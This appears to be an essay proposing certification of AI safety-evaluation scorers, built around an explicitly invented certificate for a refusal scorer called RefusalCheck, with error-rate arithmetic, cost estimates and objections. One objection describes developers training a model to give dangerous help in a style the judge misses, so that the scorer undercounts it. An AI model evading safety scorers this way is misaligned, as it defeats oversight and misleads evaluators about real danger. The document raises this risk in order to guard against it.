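EISPACK's certificate promised support and listed the systems on which the package had been tested. It did not state that the code was correct. A certificate for a safety scorer could do the same. The example below is entirely invented, including its figures. It is for RefusalCheck, a scorer that checks whether a model's reply to a dangerous request gives real help.

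| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code and data | RefusalCheck 2.1 and request set 1.3, each with a cryptographic hash |
| Judge | A downloadable model, with hashes of its weights and prompt; 16-bit arithmetic, temperature zero, batch-invariant code |
| Test sites | Two named laboratories that had no part in writing the scorer, with the machine and software versions at each |
| Known-answer tests | 500 of 500 correct through the whole harness, including empty replies, error messages and cut-off text |
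| Agreement with people | 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen replies from five named models. Found 184 of the 200 that gave help; wrongly flagged 34 of the 800 that didn't |
| Tolerance | Prompts, extracted text and percentages: exact match. Judge's verdicts on stored replies: exact on the listed systems, at most 2 changes in 1,000 elsewhere |
| Conditions | Single requests in English; replies under 4,000 tokens; complete run log |
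| Exclusions | Agents, other languages and repeated attacks; rates of help below 5%, unless people check every flagged reply; any claim that a model is safe |
| Support | A named person and address; first response within five working days; public list of known faults; funding until the expiry date |
| Dates | Issued 1 February 2027; expires 31 January 2028, or earlier if the scorer fails a quarterly check |

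The certificate gives two error rates because the 95% agreement could badly mislead a reader on its own. Suppose a model really gives help in 2% of its replies. The scorer finds 92% of those and wrongly flags 4.25% of the rest, so it reports

$$0.02 \times 0.92 + 0.98 \times 0.0425 \approx 6.0\%$$

which is three times the true rate. If $r$ is the reported rate, $s$ the share of helpful replies the scorer finds and $f$ the share of other replies it wrongly flags, a reader can correct the result with

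$$\text{true rate} = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

This recovers the 2%. But when $f$ is estimated from 800 replies, its true value could easily be between about 3% and 6%. The corrected rate would then lie between roughly 0.1% and 3.3%, which is too wide to be useful for a model that rarely gives help. This is why rates below 5% are excluded.

The labelled replies also have to be new to the scorer's authors. The Network advises evaluators to adjust a test using different items from the ones that produce the final result. The same should apply to a judge's prompt, because an author who has rewritten it to fix mistakes on 1,000 replies will get an inflated agreement rate on those replies.

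For the quarterly check, people would label 200 fresh replies from current models, and the society would suspend the certificate if the scorer got 17 or more wrong. A scorer that is still right 95% of the time would fail about one check in 40, while one whose accuracy had dropped to 88% would fail about 19 in 20.

### What it would take to certify 50 evaluations

EISPACK's first release took 3.7 person-months per routine. At that rate, 50 evaluations would need

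$$50 \times 3.7 = 185 \text{ person-months} \approx 15 \text{ person-years}$$

The total would be just under $6 million at EISPACK's cost per routine, adjusted for inflation. For comparison, a draft bill described in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) would have given CAISI, the US counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

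The estimate could be too high. EISPACK's developers had to translate and rewrite the routines as well as test them, whereas the scoring code for most evaluations already exists. Wakid and colleagues put test development at up to half of a project's total cost, which suggests a figure closer to eight person-years. Many evaluations also share code, so certifying one answer-matching routine could cover a dozen evaluations. Language models can now write much of the test code, though somebody still has to check it.

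The estimate could also be far too low. Reviewers of a safety scorer may spend months agreeing on what counts as help, because it has no mathematical definition as an eigenvalue does. If two people each spend three minutes on each of 1,000 replies, labelling takes 100 hours per scorer, or about three person-years for all 50. Agent evaluations add simulated environments that can fail in many more ways, and evaluations on dangerous subjects need reviewers with permission to see the tasks.

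Fifteen person-years seems a reasonable budget for a first round made up mostly of simple tests, but it is probably well beyond what volunteers could provide. Its biggest omission is renewal. If each yearly renewal took a third of the original work, five years of certification would need about 36 person-years. A society that raised only enough for the first round would repeat the EISPACK project's mistake of promising support without a budget for it.

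### Objections to certification

People may trust a certificate too much. A society can reduce this risk by owning the certification mark and withdrawing it from companies that misuse it, much as NIST restricts how accredited laboratories use its logo. But it can't control how journalists or politicians describe a result. The worst case is probably a model that passes a certified refusal test but is dangerous in a way the test didn't cover, because the certificate could delay the search for the danger.

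Certification could also make errors harder to remove. Suppose a contract names version 2.1 of a scorer, and version 2.2 corrects a fault that had made a company's model look safer than it was. The company passed under version 2.1, so it has a reason to resist the change. Contracts should therefore require the current certified version and set a deadline for re-grading stored outputs. Errors also persist without certification, as HAL's unchanged numbers show, and a certificate's expiry date at least forces someone to check again.

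A harder problem is that developers may train their models towards the certified scorer. RefusalCheck normally finds 92% of helpful replies. If training taught a model to give help in a style the judge usually misses, the scorer might find only half of that model's helpful replies. A model that gave help 10% of the time would get a reported rate of 8.8%, and the correction formula would lower it to 5.2%. The certificate's error rates would still be accurate for the five models in its sample. Evaluators can guard against this by having people label a sample of replies from the model under test, and they should also ask developers whether they used the scorer in training.

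Developers might gain too much influence over the society. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory third-party reviews. A company can have good reasons to want audits, so the endorsement isn't evidence of capture. But large developers can most easily lend expert reviewers and pay fees, and in the Hydrolevel case one well-placed employee and a cooperative chairman were enough to influence the society. The society could pool all fees, pay reviewers from the pool and limit how many reviewers come from any one company. Publishing the known-answer tests would let outsiders challenge a bad decision.

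The most serious practical objection may be that a benchmark could be useless by the time a society had certified it. The best scores on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, whereas EISPACK's first release took nearly three years. It makes more sense to start with parts that outlast any one benchmark, such as answer-matching code, log formats and refusal judges. A society could also issue a provisional certificate after automatic tests and a full one after people have labelled the sample. NIST's cryptographic programme took a similar step in 2024, introducing shorter-lived interim certificates because of a long queue.

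### Certify the code or send in evaluators?

Even if the scorer is certified, a developer that tests its own model decides which version to test, how hard to try and which runs to report. An independent evaluator can make those decisions instead. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and add more varied expertise. Evaluators can also read the logs and notice cheating or a broken tool.

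But evaluators need reliable code too. If ten organisations each spent 15 person-years checking the same 50 evaluations, they would use 150 person-years on work that one body could do in 15. Users of Inspect Evals have already duplicated one another's checks. If the organisations skipped the checks, a single fault in shared code could affect all ten.

If a government could pay for independent evaluators or certified scorers but not both, the evaluators would be the better choice for deciding whether a company may release a dangerous model. An evaluator who reads the logs has a fair chance of noticing a broken scorer, but certifying a scorer does not help anyone notice that the developer tried only weak prompts.

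Certification becomes more worthwhile once several evaluators use the same tests, because ten organisations could split the work of the first round at about 18 person-months each. Certification would also help them settle disputes. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. With the original run logs and a certified scorer, a second organisation could re-score the stored outputs before anyone paid for new runs.
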